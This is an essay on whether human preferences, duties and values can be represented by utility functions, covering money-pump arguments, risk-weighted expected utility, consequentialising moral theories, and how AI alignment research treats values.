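In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no real-valued utility function, with or without expected utility, can represent a lexicographic order on pairs of real numbers. Each option can be written as a pair (x, y), where x is the amount of safety and y the amount of enjoyment. If a utility function u represented the order, then for every x there would be a gap on the number line between u(x, 0) and the greater value u(x, 1), because Maria prefers (x, 1) to (x, 0). For any larger amount of safety x′, she prefers (x′, 0) to (x, 1), so the gap for x′ would lie entirely above the gap for x, and no two gaps would overlap.

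Every gap contains a fraction, because there is a fraction between any two different real numbers. If we pick one fraction from each gap, every real number x has a fraction of its own. But Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers than fractions, so this is impossible and u can't exist.

If there were only finitely many options, we could avoid the problem by numbering them from worst to best. The problem returns when the options include lotteries, even over only three outcomes. Maria's risk of death can be any real number from 0 to 1, and at each risk below 1 the remaining probability can go to the concert or to dinner, so Debreu's proof works as before.

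Melvin Hausner proved, also in 1954, that preferences satisfying completeness, transitivity and independence, but not necessarily continuity, can be represented by a list of numbers for each outcome instead of a single utility (as stated in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025). To compare gambles, we average each place in the list separately, using the probabilities as weights. We then compare the first numbers, moving to the next only if they are equal. Suppose Maria's outcomes are death (−1, 0), dinner (0, 0.7) and the concert (0, 1). A 99.9% chance of the concert and a 0.1% chance of death averages (−0.001, 0.999). Maria prefers a certain dinner, (0, 0.7), because 0 is greater than −0.001. If continuity holds too, one number per outcome is enough.

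Shakerinava and colleagues suggest lists like these as rewards for machines with a critical safety requirement. The lists are much less convincing as a description of people. Hardly any two options carry exactly the same risk of death, so someone with Maria's order would almost never consider enjoyment and would not, for example, cross a street to hear a concert.

### Taboo trade-offs

Many people say that some things should never be exchanged for money. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock et al., 2000) examines how people react when someone considers such an exchange, which the paper calls a taboo trade-off.

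In one experiment, participants read about Robert, a hospital administrator. Some read that he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for five-year-old Johnny or on other needs, such as better equipment and higher salaries for doctors. Others read that he had one liver for two dying boys, which the researchers call a tragic trade-off. The stories also varied in what Robert chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought.

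Participants thought better of Robert if he took a long time to choose between two boys, but worse of him if he took a long time to weigh a boy's life against money, even if he paid for the transplant in the end. Participants who had read about the taboo trade-off were also more willing to volunteer for a campaign to promote organ donation, an effect the researchers call moral cleansing.

Raz would expect this. He argued that refusing even to consider certain exchanges is part of some relationships, so a person who seriously works out what a marriage is worth in money has already failed to understand it. But the experiment doesn't show that participants give life absolute priority over money, because they were judging how somebody else made a decision and didn't have to manage the budget themselves. Better equipment and doctors would presumably save other patients, so Robert's choice was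 partly between lives, though the story didn't present it that way.

The usual reply is that people often trade safety for money, as when they take dangerous jobs for higher pay or buy cars without every available safety feature. Governments also do this openly. For 2023, the US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at $13.2 million when it assessed new rules. Such figures are based on what people would pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $132 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.2 million to prevent one expected death.

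A utility function can put life and money on one scale even for a person whom no amount of money would persuade to die. Suppose Maria's death has a utility of 0, her present life 100, and the best life money could buy her 110. A 1-in-100,000 risk of death lowers her expected utility by about 0.001, and she would accept it for a sum that raised her utility by slightly more than that. But she would refuse any risk above about 9.1%, however much money came with it, because (1 − 0.091) × 110 is only about 100. Her preferences satisfy continuity even though she would accept money for a small risk of death but not for certain death.

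So the way people treat small risks is good evidence against absolute priority, and their refusal to sell their lives is not evidence for it. But neither shows that they rank everything on one scale. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected cost estimates for 587 ways of saving lives in the United States. The median cost of saving one year of life was $19,000 for medical measures and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. Some of this spread reflects which measures analysts chose to study, and different institutions pay for them, so we can't infer any one person's preferences from it. Still, we would expect such a spread if societies settled these trade-offs case by case, but not if they applied a single price for a year of life.

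I think "many local bargains" is the better description of individuals too. People can usually trade two goods against each other where they have practice and a going rate, as with pay and small risks at work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly consider it suitable for machines to learn a person's goals as a reward function only for narrow tasks where people are willing to put their values on a common scale. A going rate for dangerous work would help Maria decide whether an oil rig job pays enough, but not what salary would make law better than music.

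## Must a rational person's preferences fit a utility function?

People who choose inconsistently, or who can't rank a career in law against one in music, may be making a mistake. The best argument for this is that such preferences can lead a person to pay for something she could have kept for free. Decision theorists call a series of trades with this result a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses money pumps to defend completeness, transitivity and independence, and something close to a money pump to defend continuity. If his arguments work, a rational person's preferences must fit a utility function, however people actually choose.

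### Paying to go in a circle

Gustafsson's first example, which dates from 1955, is about a dean who has three contracts for a new professor. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000 a year, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate cares more about rank than about a $500 difference in salary, so she prefers A to B and B to C. But she cares more about a $1,000 difference than about rank, so she prefers C to A. She starts with A, and the dean charges $20 for each swap:

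| Swap | Gives up | Receives | Her reason | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $1,000 more salary | $20 |
| 2 | C | B | Higher rank for $500 less | $40 |
| 3 | B | A | Higher rank for $500 less | $60 |

She now has A again and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start over.

If the candidate knew the dean's plan, she could avoid this by stopping at C, because she would foresee that she would pay to swap B for A. But Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) showed in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* that foresight doesn't help against every money pump. In the version in Gustafsson's book, adapted here to the dean, the candidate holds A and knows that the dean will make up to three offers. The trading ends as soon as she accepts one. First, she can pay $20 to keep A. If she refuses, she can swap A for B at no charge, and if she refuses that too, A for C at no charge.

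She reasons backwards from the last offer. She prefers C to A, so she would accept C if she got that far. So the second offer is really a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A minus $20. She pays if she prefers A to B by more than $20. Yet she could have kept A without paying by refusing all three offers.

Circular preferences don't become reasonable just because few people ever meet such a dean. Anyone who acts on them would pay money and get nothing for it if she met one, even if she knew about all the offers and reasoned correctly.

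### Losing a raise without objecting

Incomplete preferences are harder to exploit. Maria has no preference between law and music, and a $1,000 raise in the law job doesn't change that. Suppose she has the law job with the raise, swaps it for music, and then swaps music for the law job without the raise. She never accepts anything she ranks below what she has at the time, but she ends up without the raise, which she could have kept.

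Maria doesn't have to make either swap, though. Gustafsson concedes that she might stop at music, so a dealer couldn't count on a profit. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that she can rule out the loss by never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up A-plus for music, she would refuse A, because A is worse than A-plus. She could do this without deciding whether law is better than music.

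Gustafsson also describes a money pump meant to force a loss. Suppose Maria has a law offer and will get up to four chances to exchange it. Trading again ends when she accepts an exchange. She has no preference between law and music at any of the salaries involved.

| Offer | If she accepts | What she expects if she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law with $1,000 less | Law with $2,000 less, or music |
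| 2 | Law with $2,000 less | Music |
| 3 | Music | Her original law offer, or music with $1,000 less |
| 4 | Music with $1,000 less | Her original law offer |

At the fourth offer she might choose either option. So at the third she would take music as a precaution, because refusing could leave her with the lower-paid music job and couldn't get her anything she prefers to music. At the second she might take the law job with $2,000 less, or refuse and get music. So at the first offer she takes the law job with $1,000 less, again as a precaution. She has given up $1,000 a year that she could have kept by refusing all four offers.

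Thornley's rule blocks this as well. By the fourth offer, Maria has turned down music at full pay, so she won't accept music at $1,000 less. She can refuse every offer and keep her original job. Gustafsson acknowledges that his argument works only if a rational choice depends on the options still open and not on earlier offers. He calls this principle decision-tree separability.

He defends the principle by arguing that a lost option is a sunk cost. Imagine two people with Maria's preferences who must each choose between music and law without the raise. One of them turned down law with the raise last week, and the other never had that offer. Thornley's rule forbids only the first person from choosing law, although the jobs and the preferences are the same. If they care only about the work and the salary, it is odd that last week's offer should matter.

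But people who fall for sunk costs usually choose something they like less because of what they have already spent. Maria doesn't do that here if she follows Thornley's rule. Her preferences leave the choice open, and the rule settles it in a way that keeps her from ending up with an outcome she ranks below one she could have had. It may look untidy for her choice to depend on the past, but this doesn't leave her worse off by her own standards.

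The rule needs changing when chance is involved. If Maria gives up a secure job to start a business and the business fails, every remaining option may be worse than the job she gave up, and the rule would forbid them all. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) addresses such problems by applying a similar idea to whole plans. The person starts with a plan that she ranks below no other available plan, and keeps to it where her preferences don't settle the choice. Petersen proved that a person's preferences can stay incomplete without leading her to follow a dominated plan, meaning one worse than another she could have followed.

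### Pressure to complete one's preferences

Even if Maria can avoid losses, she might do better by making up her mind. John Wentworth once argued that there was nothing wrong with incomplete preferences, but he changed his view in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with David Lorell. They imagine that they have to share a pizza, and that either of them can veto a swap for another one:

| Pizza | David's utility | John's utility |
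|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. So as a pair, they have incomplete preferences with the same structure as Maria's. Pepperoni corresponds to law with the raise, mushroom to law without it, and anchovy to music.

Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second, so they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. David averages 2 and John averages 1.5. If they agree in advance to allow both swaps, they eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time. David's average rises to 2.5 and John's to 2.

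If David's concession came up more often than John's, David could lose by always allowing the swap. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making each veto apply with a set probability. For example, if 80% of the offers were to swap anchovy for pepperoni, David could allow a quarter of those swaps. They would then eat anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni would replace all the mushroom.

With the agreement, they act like one person who ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that anyone with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them. They admit the argument needs more work, partly because two people who expect different offers might not find an agreement that suits both.

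Thornley objected in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that the argument considers only a "myopic veto rule", under which an agent refuses a swap if it would lower any of the agent's utility functions. A person with incomplete preferences doesn't have to follow that rule. Maria can accept a swap that she has no preference about, so she could make both profitable swaps without first completing her preferences.

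Maria has to plan ahead to be sure of the gain, because a rule about options already turned down would also let her refuse both swaps. This gives Wentworth and Lorell a partial reply. Suppose she can also choose between plans at random, and she picks a plan that no other plan, random or not, beats on both of her utility functions. That plan has the highest expected score on some weighted average of the two functions, so an observer could describe her as maximising that average. But the weights depend on which plan she picks, and if she faced another set of offers with the same preferences, she could pick a plan that implies different weights. A single utility function would therefore fit what she did in one situation without describing the preferences she had all along.

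The case for completeness is therefore much weaker than the case against circular preferences. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) also argue in *Small amendment arguments* that incomplete preferences can be rational. They analyse the small-improvement argument and two variants, and conclude that these arguments need not reveal any problem for rational choice.

### Sticking to a plan

Doubts about completeness also cast doubt on Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity and for the full version of independence, because both assume completeness. But his separate money pump argument against the clearest violations of independence doesn't assume it.

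Suppose Maria makes the Allais choices with dollar prizes. She prefers a certain $1 million to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But she prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Suppose also that she would trade a certain $1 million for a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million.

She now has a guaranteed $1 million, and someone is about to spin a wheel that has an 11% chance of stopping on red. If it does, she can swap her million for a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. She knows she would accept, so before the spin she effectively has the lottery with the 1% chance of nothing, which she likes less than the certain million. She therefore pays $10 to cancel the offer in advance, although she could have kept the whole million by turning the offer down. If she would instead keep a certain million over the 10-in-11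 gamble, a similar trick can make her lose money on her other Allais choice.

The philosopher Edward McClennen responds to such cases with resolute choice, which means adopting a plan and carrying it out even when one would choose differently without the plan. A resolute Maria plans to refuse the swap, refuses it if red comes up, and saves her $10. A resolute candidate could also turn down all the dean's offers and keep contract A.

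Gustafsson objects that once red has come up, Maria prefers the gamble and no longer has her reason for planning to refuse it. If she refuses anyway, she chooses against her own preference. If she changes her preference to match the plan, she no longer has the preferences that the money pump was meant to discredit, so the argument has succeeded. And if the plan makes her unable to accept, she has the option of binding herself in advance, which the original problem didn't include.

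She might instead care about keeping to her plans. She could then prefer the million to "took the gamble and broke my plan" but not to "took the gamble", because these would be different outcomes. The economist Mark Machina gives an example in which caring about the past seems reasonable. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. If Abigail wins the toss, the mother wants her to have the treat.

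Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, and that a fair result is a different outcome from an unfair one. He thinks it is irrational to care in the same way about keeping to a plan that no longer has a purpose. He needs some such limit, because if any difference in history could count as a different outcome, no series of choices would violate the axioms. But he acknowledges that the limit is a substantive restriction on what people may rationally care about, which a purely formal theory of choice would not impose. Someone who values carrying out her plans can reject this restriction, and the money pump then fails in her case.

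### Giving risk its own weight

A review of Lara Buchak's 2013 book *Risk and Rationality* lists three possible responses to the Allais choices. We can call them irrational, redescribe the outcomes so that the choices fit expected utility, or give up expected utility as the standard. Buchak chooses the third. She argues that a rational person must count any improvement to a possible outcome in a gamble's favour, but doesn't have to weight it in proportion to its probability.

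Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, orders a gamble's outcomes from the worst, with utility u₁, to the best, with utility uₙ. If Pᵢ is the probability of getting uᵢ or better, the gamble's value is

REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The utility u₁ counts in full because the person is sure to get at least that much. Each further increase in utility is weighted by r(p), where p is the chance of getting at least that far and r is the risk function, which rises continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the person is cautious and values a gamble at the average result of playing it twice and keeping the worse outcome.

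Let nothing have a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1, and $5 million a utility of 2. In the Allais lottery with three outcomes, the chance of at least $1 million is 99% and the chance of $5 million is 10%, so with r(p) = p² its value is 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901. The four options come out as follows:

| Option | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million for certain | 1 | 1 |
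| 10% chance of $5 million, 89% of $1 million, 1% of nothing | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing | 0.20 | 0.0200 |
| 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 0.11 | 0.0121 |

The risk-weighted value is higher for the certain million in the first pair and for the 10% chance of $5 million in the second, so Maria should make the Allais choices. With the same utilities, the first lottery has a higher expected utility than the certain million.

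Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that John Quiggin proposed the same formula in 1982 to describe how people choose, but Buchak uses it to say how they may rationally choose. The theory also respects stochastic dominance, which means that it ranks one gamble above another if the first gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of utility, and a better chance for some level. Easwaran extends the theory to people who give infinite weight to the worst outcome, and shows that they can respect stochastic dominance too.

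However, risk-weighting doesn't protect people from money pumps. With the numbers above, a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million has a value of (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, which is more than the value of the certain million. Maria would therefore pay the $10 to cancel the offer unless she was resolute. Anyone who thinks it is rational to follow Buchak's theory has to accept either that payment or some form of commitment to plans.

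Another problem for the theory is that the $1 million, which is attractive because it seems certain, isn't a certain outcome. Outcomes are supposed to include everything the person cares about, and a millionaire can still fall ill or lose her family. Suppose the rest of Maria's life adds a normally distributed uncertainty to every prize, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the utility scale above. With r(p) = p², the million is then worth about 0.887 and the first lottery about 0.900, so the Allais preference disappears. It returns only if the standard deviation is below about 0.09. In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) responds to critics of how her theory handles the Allais choices. The problem makes it less clear that risk-weighting explains why the choices seem reasonable, though it doesn't show that expected utility is the only rational rule.

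### What the theorems prove

Writers on AI often cite "coherence theorems" to support the claim that rational agents maximise expected utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* is a well-known example. It argues that an agent either acts consistently with some utility function or defeats its own purposes, for example by paying for taxis that take it in a circle.

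Thornley objects that the theorems people usually cite don't establish this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't describe what happens to someone who violates the four axioms. Dutch book theorems do concern guaranteed losses, but they apply to beliefs. If Maria thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of no rain, she should be willing to pay 60 cents for each of two tickets, one paying $1 if it rains and the other $1 if it doesn't. She would spend $1.20 to receive exactly $1. This is a good reason for her probabilities to add up to 100%, but not for her preferences to be complete.

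One commenter on Thornley's post replied that the post's title is wrong because the theorems do exist, and that Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness. The first complaint is mostly about what counts as a "coherence theorem". The second is about money pumps like Gustafsson's, which do connect the axioms with losses but need further assumptions, such as that options already turned down are irrelevant. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales concluded that even if advanced AI systems avoid exploitation, it doesn't follow that they will act as if they maximised expected utility.

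Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes a more modest claim that survives these objections, that the arguments describe a pressure on agents. Someone who notices that she keeps paying for nothing has a reason to change her preferences or the way she acts on them. The pressure is strong for circular preferences but much weaker for incomplete ones, since a person can avoid the losses by planning. Violating continuity doesn't even lead to a certain loss. On Gustafsson's account, someone who puts avoiding death before everything else would pay a fixed sum to remove even a one-in-a-trillion chance of dying, which may seem excessive but does make her slightly safer.

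None of these arguments shows what anyone should prefer. Yudkowsky accepts that his reasoning gives no reason to prefer Berkeley to San Francisco, and that there are at least six consistent ways to rank three pizza toppings. A person with any of those rankings would avoid paying for trades that lead back to the topping they started with. A parent who always ranks a tidy house above her child's happiness can satisfy the four axioms, and so can a parent with the opposite ranking. If Maria did decide that she ought to rank law against music, she would satisfy completeness by putting either one first.

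## Can duties, promises and relationships be written as utilities?

The four axioms don't limit what a person may prefer, so they seem to allow preferences about duties just as they allow preferences about concerts and salaries. But whether someone has done her duty often depends on facts that a simple list of outcomes omits, such as what else she could have chosen, who was acting and what she promised last week.

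### The last apple

The standard example comes from Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). A guest at dinner can take the only apple left in the fruit basket or have nothing. She would like the apple but thinks it rude to take the last one, so she has nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one.

Let x be having nothing, y the first apple and z the second. The guest chooses x from {x, y}, but y from {x, y, z}. Bossert and Suzumura (2008) point out in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* that this violates several standard consistency conditions, including one that economists call α. Under α, someone who chooses an option from a set should also choose it from any smaller set that contains it. The guest chose y when all three options were available, so she should still choose it when z is removed. No utility function over x, y and z fits her choices either,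 because choosing x from {x, y} requires u(x) > u(y), and choosing y from {x, y, z} requires u(y) ≥ u(x).

We can repair this by describing the outcomes more fully. If "taking an apple and leaving another" has a utility of 2, "having nothing" 1 and "taking the last apple" 0, the guest picks the available option with the highest utility both times.

Bossert and Suzumura prefer to keep the original outcomes and treat good manners as a limit on what the guest may choose. They list forbidden pairs, each made up of a set of options and one option that nobody may take from that set. A preference relation then only has to account for her choices among the permitted options. If the guest is starving, the fuller descriptions let hunger raise the utility of taking the last apple above that of having nothing, whereas a forbidden pair rules out the apple however hungry she is.

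Ordinary expected utility can explain some apparent inconsistencies without either repair. Another of Sen's examples is a person who would accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Suppose tea in a drug-free home is worth 10 to her, staying home 5, and tea in a home with cocaine 2. If she initially thinks there is a 10% chance of drugs, accepting has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, so she goes. When the acquaintance offers cocaine, she learns that tea there is worth only 2, so she stays home.

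People may also care about who makes a choice, as Sen emphasises in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997). A guest at a garden party may hope the host will lead him to the most comfortable chair, but hesitate to take it himself. Here too we can treat "the host gave me the chair" and "I grabbed the chair" as different outcomes.

Sen drew a stronger conclusion from such cases, that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's aims, values or norms. The repair supports his conclusion, since we know to treat the last apple as a different option from other apples only because we know about table manners.

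### Turning a duty into a ranking

Moral philosophers apply the same technique to whole moral theories and call it consequentialising. Consequentialism holds that an action is right exactly when no available alternative has a better outcome. A rule such as "keep your promises" seems to conflict with this, because breaking a promise sometimes does more good. *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) quotes a 1993 passage in which James Dreier explains how to remove the conflict. We count whatever is relevant about an action, according to the moral theory, as part of its outcome. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence.

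We still have to decide whose promises count, and when. Suppose Maria has promised to help a friend move house today. In one case, keeping her promise will cause two colleagues to break theirs. In another, it will leave her so tired that she breaks two promises of her own next week. Someone who believes in a strict duty to keep promises will say that she should keep today's promise in both cases. The table subtracts 1 for each broken promise that counts:

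| Which broken promises count | Colleagues case: keep | Colleagues case: break | Next week case: keep | Next week case: break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | −2 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Only Maria's | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Only those Maria breaks today | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Only the scoring in the last row favours keeping today's promise both times. That scoring depends on who is acting and on the date, so philosophers call it agent-relative and time-relative. Maria's colleagues need different functions, and Maria needs a new one tomorrow even though her values haven't changed.

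A single function over her whole history could produce the same choices if each day's promises counted for far more than all later ones together. She can't change the past, so today's promises would always determine her choice. But nobody thinks a promise matters more because it is due on Monday instead of Tuesday.

Relationships also require agent-relative functions. McNaughton and Rawling note in *Deontological ethics* (2011) that common-sense morality recognises special obligations. An obvious example is what parents owe their own children. Each parent's function has to give extra weight to that parent's own child.

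Douglas Portmore's version of the method covers all such cases. *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, a guest post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, describes it as ranking the possible worlds an agent could bring about by which she ought to prefer. This makes the method very flexible, but we have to know what Maria ought to prefer before we can write down her ranking.

A ban without exceptions is harder to turn into numbers. Dreier would give promise-breaking a negative weight so great that nothing else, in any amount, could outweigh it. Such a ranking violates continuity, just as an absolute priority for safety does, so no utility function can represent it once risk is involved. A large but finite penalty avoids this problem and also allows Maria to miss a lunch appointment to save a stranger's life, which most people think she should do.

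### Where the method fails

According to *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, Dreier, Portmore and others hold that any plausible moral theory can be restated as a form of consequentialism, while Campbell Brown denies that every moral theory can. Brown divides consequentialism into three conditions and argues that each one rules out some moral theories.

One condition, agent neutrality, requires the same ranking for everybody, which excludes Maria's. Consequentialists care about this condition because much of their theory's appeal lies in the thought that it can't be wrong to bring about the best outcome, which is less compelling if "best" means "best relative to Maria". *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* argues that a neutral theory can include duties like Maria's if it assesses outcomes in first-person terms, since everyone could then rank "I break a promise" equally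 low. But a utility function doesn't need to be agent-neutral to describe Maria, because it only has to fit her.

Brown's condition against moral dilemmas is harder to meet. Suppose Maria has carelessly promised to be in two places at once. Some philosophers believe that she will act wrongly whatever she does. No ranking of the two outcomes can reproduce that verdict, because at least one outcome must be best or tied for best, and choosing it would then be right. Giving both outcomes low utilities would mark them as bad without making both choices wrong.

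The remaining condition, dominance, in effect requires a theory's verdicts about different sets of options to fit together in one ranking. In some cases they seem not to. Suppose Maria can rescue a stranger from a burning building, but only by losing an arm. Many people would say that she may do it or not. Now suppose she could rescue two strangers and still lose only one arm. She may still do nothing, but if she goes in, it would be wrong to rescue only one. Rescuing one person is therefore as acceptable as doing nothing when those are the only options, but worse than doing nothing when she could also rescue both.

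We could repair this as we did the apple case, by distinguishing "rescued one" from "rescued one and left the other to die". But if an outcome can always include the options the person turned down, no two sets of options need share an outcome, and it is hard to see how any verdicts could be inconsistent.

### Scoring whatever happens

If outcomes can include every detail of what happened, any behaviour fits some utility function. We can give a utility of 1 to the history of everything a person did and 0 to every other history. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues illustrate this with someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. We might reasonably guess that this person gets more utility from an apple than from an orange, but a function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else fits the evidence equally well.

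The AI researcher Rohin Shah gave a version in 2018 that also works when events are uncertain. We write down what an agent would do in every situation, then assign a utility of 1 to each history in which it does those things and 0 to the rest. The agent then maximises expected utility whatever else happens, even if it is a robot that only twitches. The job candidate who paid a dean $60 to get back her original contract would also count as a utility maximiser.

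Some utility function fits everything a person does, but this tells us nothing about the person. The function for the fruit buyer gives 0 to every history in which she buys anything else, and we can't use it to predict what she would buy if apples became more expensive. It also fits only her choices. If she says she has no preference between two careers, a function that ranks every history doesn't represent that gap in her preferences.

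One response is to allow only short functions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that utility functions are useful in practice largely because people design them to be compact. For example, a rule for adding up fruit is much shorter than a record of every purchase. But a short function that fits most of someone's behaviour may still omit a duty that matters only rarely.

### Which differences count

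John Broome proposed a more principled limit in *Weighing Goods* (1991). He argued that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

Broome discusses a man called Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than climb mountains, because climbing frightens him. He would rather stay home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather climb than stay home, because turning down a climb to stay home would be cowardly. His preferences are circular unless staying home after refusing a climb is a different outcome from staying home after refusing Rome. On Broome's test, Maurice may treat these as different outcomes only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Whether his preferences are consistent therefore depends on whether avoiding cowardice is a good reason for that preference or only an excuse.

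The test gives sensible answers about the guest and the robot. Good manners can justify the guest's preference for leaving an apple, but nothing seems to justify the robot's preference for one pattern of twitches over another. The test is less helpful with Emily, who picked a mug at random and then refused £1 to swap it. People who disagree about whether it is rational for her to care that the mug is already hers will also disagree about whether she is consistent.

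Like Gustafsson's limit on caring about old plans, the test depends on a view about which preferences are rational, so it is unsuitable for predicting behaviour. For example, a man who always steps over cracks in the pavement may have no good reason to, but a utility function that leaves out the cracks will mispredict where he steps.

### When the ranking is right

Even a function that ranked every outcome exactly as Maria does could omit some of what matters to her. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two people, one of whom is his wife. A function can get the choice right by giving her survival a higher number. But if the man saves her because he has concluded that morality permits husbands to favour their wives in such situations, Williams thinks he has had "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped he would save her simply because she is his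 wife.

Consequentialists can answer that they are defining which actions are right, not how people should decide. Brown uses this definition and gives the example of sleep, since trying to fall asleep makes it harder. A husband may similarly do best by never consulting a ranking. The answer also works for a utility function that only describes his choices, but it doesn't help anyone who proposes to calculate the score and act on it.

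Elizabeth Anderson objects in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people value things in different ways as well as to different degrees. They love their children, respect strangers, admire paintings and use tools, and each attitude has its own emotions and standards of conduct. Maria might give up the same holiday to visit a sick friend or to get her car repaired. The visit and the repair would then have the same utility, although she would grieve if she lost the friend and gladly accept a replacement for the car.

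A defender could include grief and replacement in the outcomes and score them. But Anderson also thinks scoring outcomes gets the explanation backwards. Maria wants her friend to recover because she cares about her friend, so the value of the recovery depends on the value of the person.

Words such as "loyal" and "brave" also convey more than a number can, because they describe an action as well as judging it. Philosophers call such values thick. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues contrast them with "preference", a thin concept that records only that one option ranks above another. Applying a thick value can take a lot of thought. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, we have to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action made it easier. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three steps: a person assesses the options by each value separately,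 weighs these assessments against each other where possible, and then decides. A utility function represents only the result of the weighing.

### Ambition or pressure

The reasons behind a ranking matter most to someone who wants to help. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who puts her career before her relationships. Her choices look the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure, but a good friend would respond very differently in each case.

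A utility function might reflect the difference if it covered enough outcomes. If Maria works late only because her parents expect it, she would presumably go home earlier if they could never find out. Her preferences about that situation would reveal the pressure, though a record of her working hours would not. But nobody can ask her about every situation, and Edelman and colleagues add that choosing informative questions already requires some understanding of values. For example, we might find out whether she values integrity by asking if she would keep a promise under pressure, but we would think of that question only if we knew what integrity was.

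A complete ranking also wouldn't show which preferences should count. Economists and philosophers have proposed excluding choices people make because of addiction, or correcting preferences for bias and missing information, as Harsanyi did for the patient who asked for the wrong medicine. Edelman and colleagues object that these corrections depend on judgements that can't be derived from the preferences themselves, such as what counts as full information.

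"Thick models of value" are a proposed alternative to bare rankings that also represent how values support one another and what justifies them. Such a model could record that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible. In one early method, moral graph elicitation, a language model interviews people about difficult cases, such as what ChatGPT should say to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply, such as whether it is kind or supportive, rather than which side they take.

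Thick models also have problems. Their designers must decide what counts as a value, and one approach excludes "acquiring wealth" as merely a means to other things, though some people might value wealth for itself. Edelman and colleagues describe the models as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples. It is too early to say whether they would handle new situations better than a well-designed utility function.

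### How AI researchers treat values

Research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act according to human values, mostly relies on preferences. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, started with four influential papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept 94 that treated value alignment as a central topic. Two people read and classified each paper. Of the 94 papers, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences in their place, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. They classed the treatment of values as thin in 66% of the papers and thick in 3%.

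Some of these results are unsurprising given the sample. The four original papers helped establish a method of training AI systems in which a program learns a score from people's preferences and the system then maximises that score, so papers that build on them will use preferences and maximisation almost by default. The 79% figure is more reliable than the 66% or the 3%, because the two readers agreed 75% of the time about whether a paper defined values but only 53% of the time about whether it was thin or thick.

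Researchers can sometimes leave values undefined without making a mistake. A researcher can train a program to write clearer summaries without a theory of value. The omission matters more if the researcher then claims that the program follows human values, because readers can't check that claim without knowing what "human values" means.

### Describing without explaining

Defenders of utility functions can accept most of these criticisms and reply that a utility function only has to put outcomes in the right order, not explain anything. Brown likewise defines consequentialism as the claim that the right actions are always the ones with the best outcomes, whether or not those outcomes make them right.

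Brown considers an objection to treating such a match as enough. If you hire someone to paint your red house blue, and he builds a blue copy instead, your own house is still red. Similarly, a ranking that agrees with a moral theory about every action may still belong to a different theory. Brown suggests that consequentialists can answer by defining "the good" as whatever people ought to maximise. Any theory whose verdicts fit a ranking then counts as consequentialist. Economists do something similar when they define utility by preference. In both cases the definition guarantees the match, but the ranking can no longer explain why Maria should keep her promise, because we used her duty to construct it.

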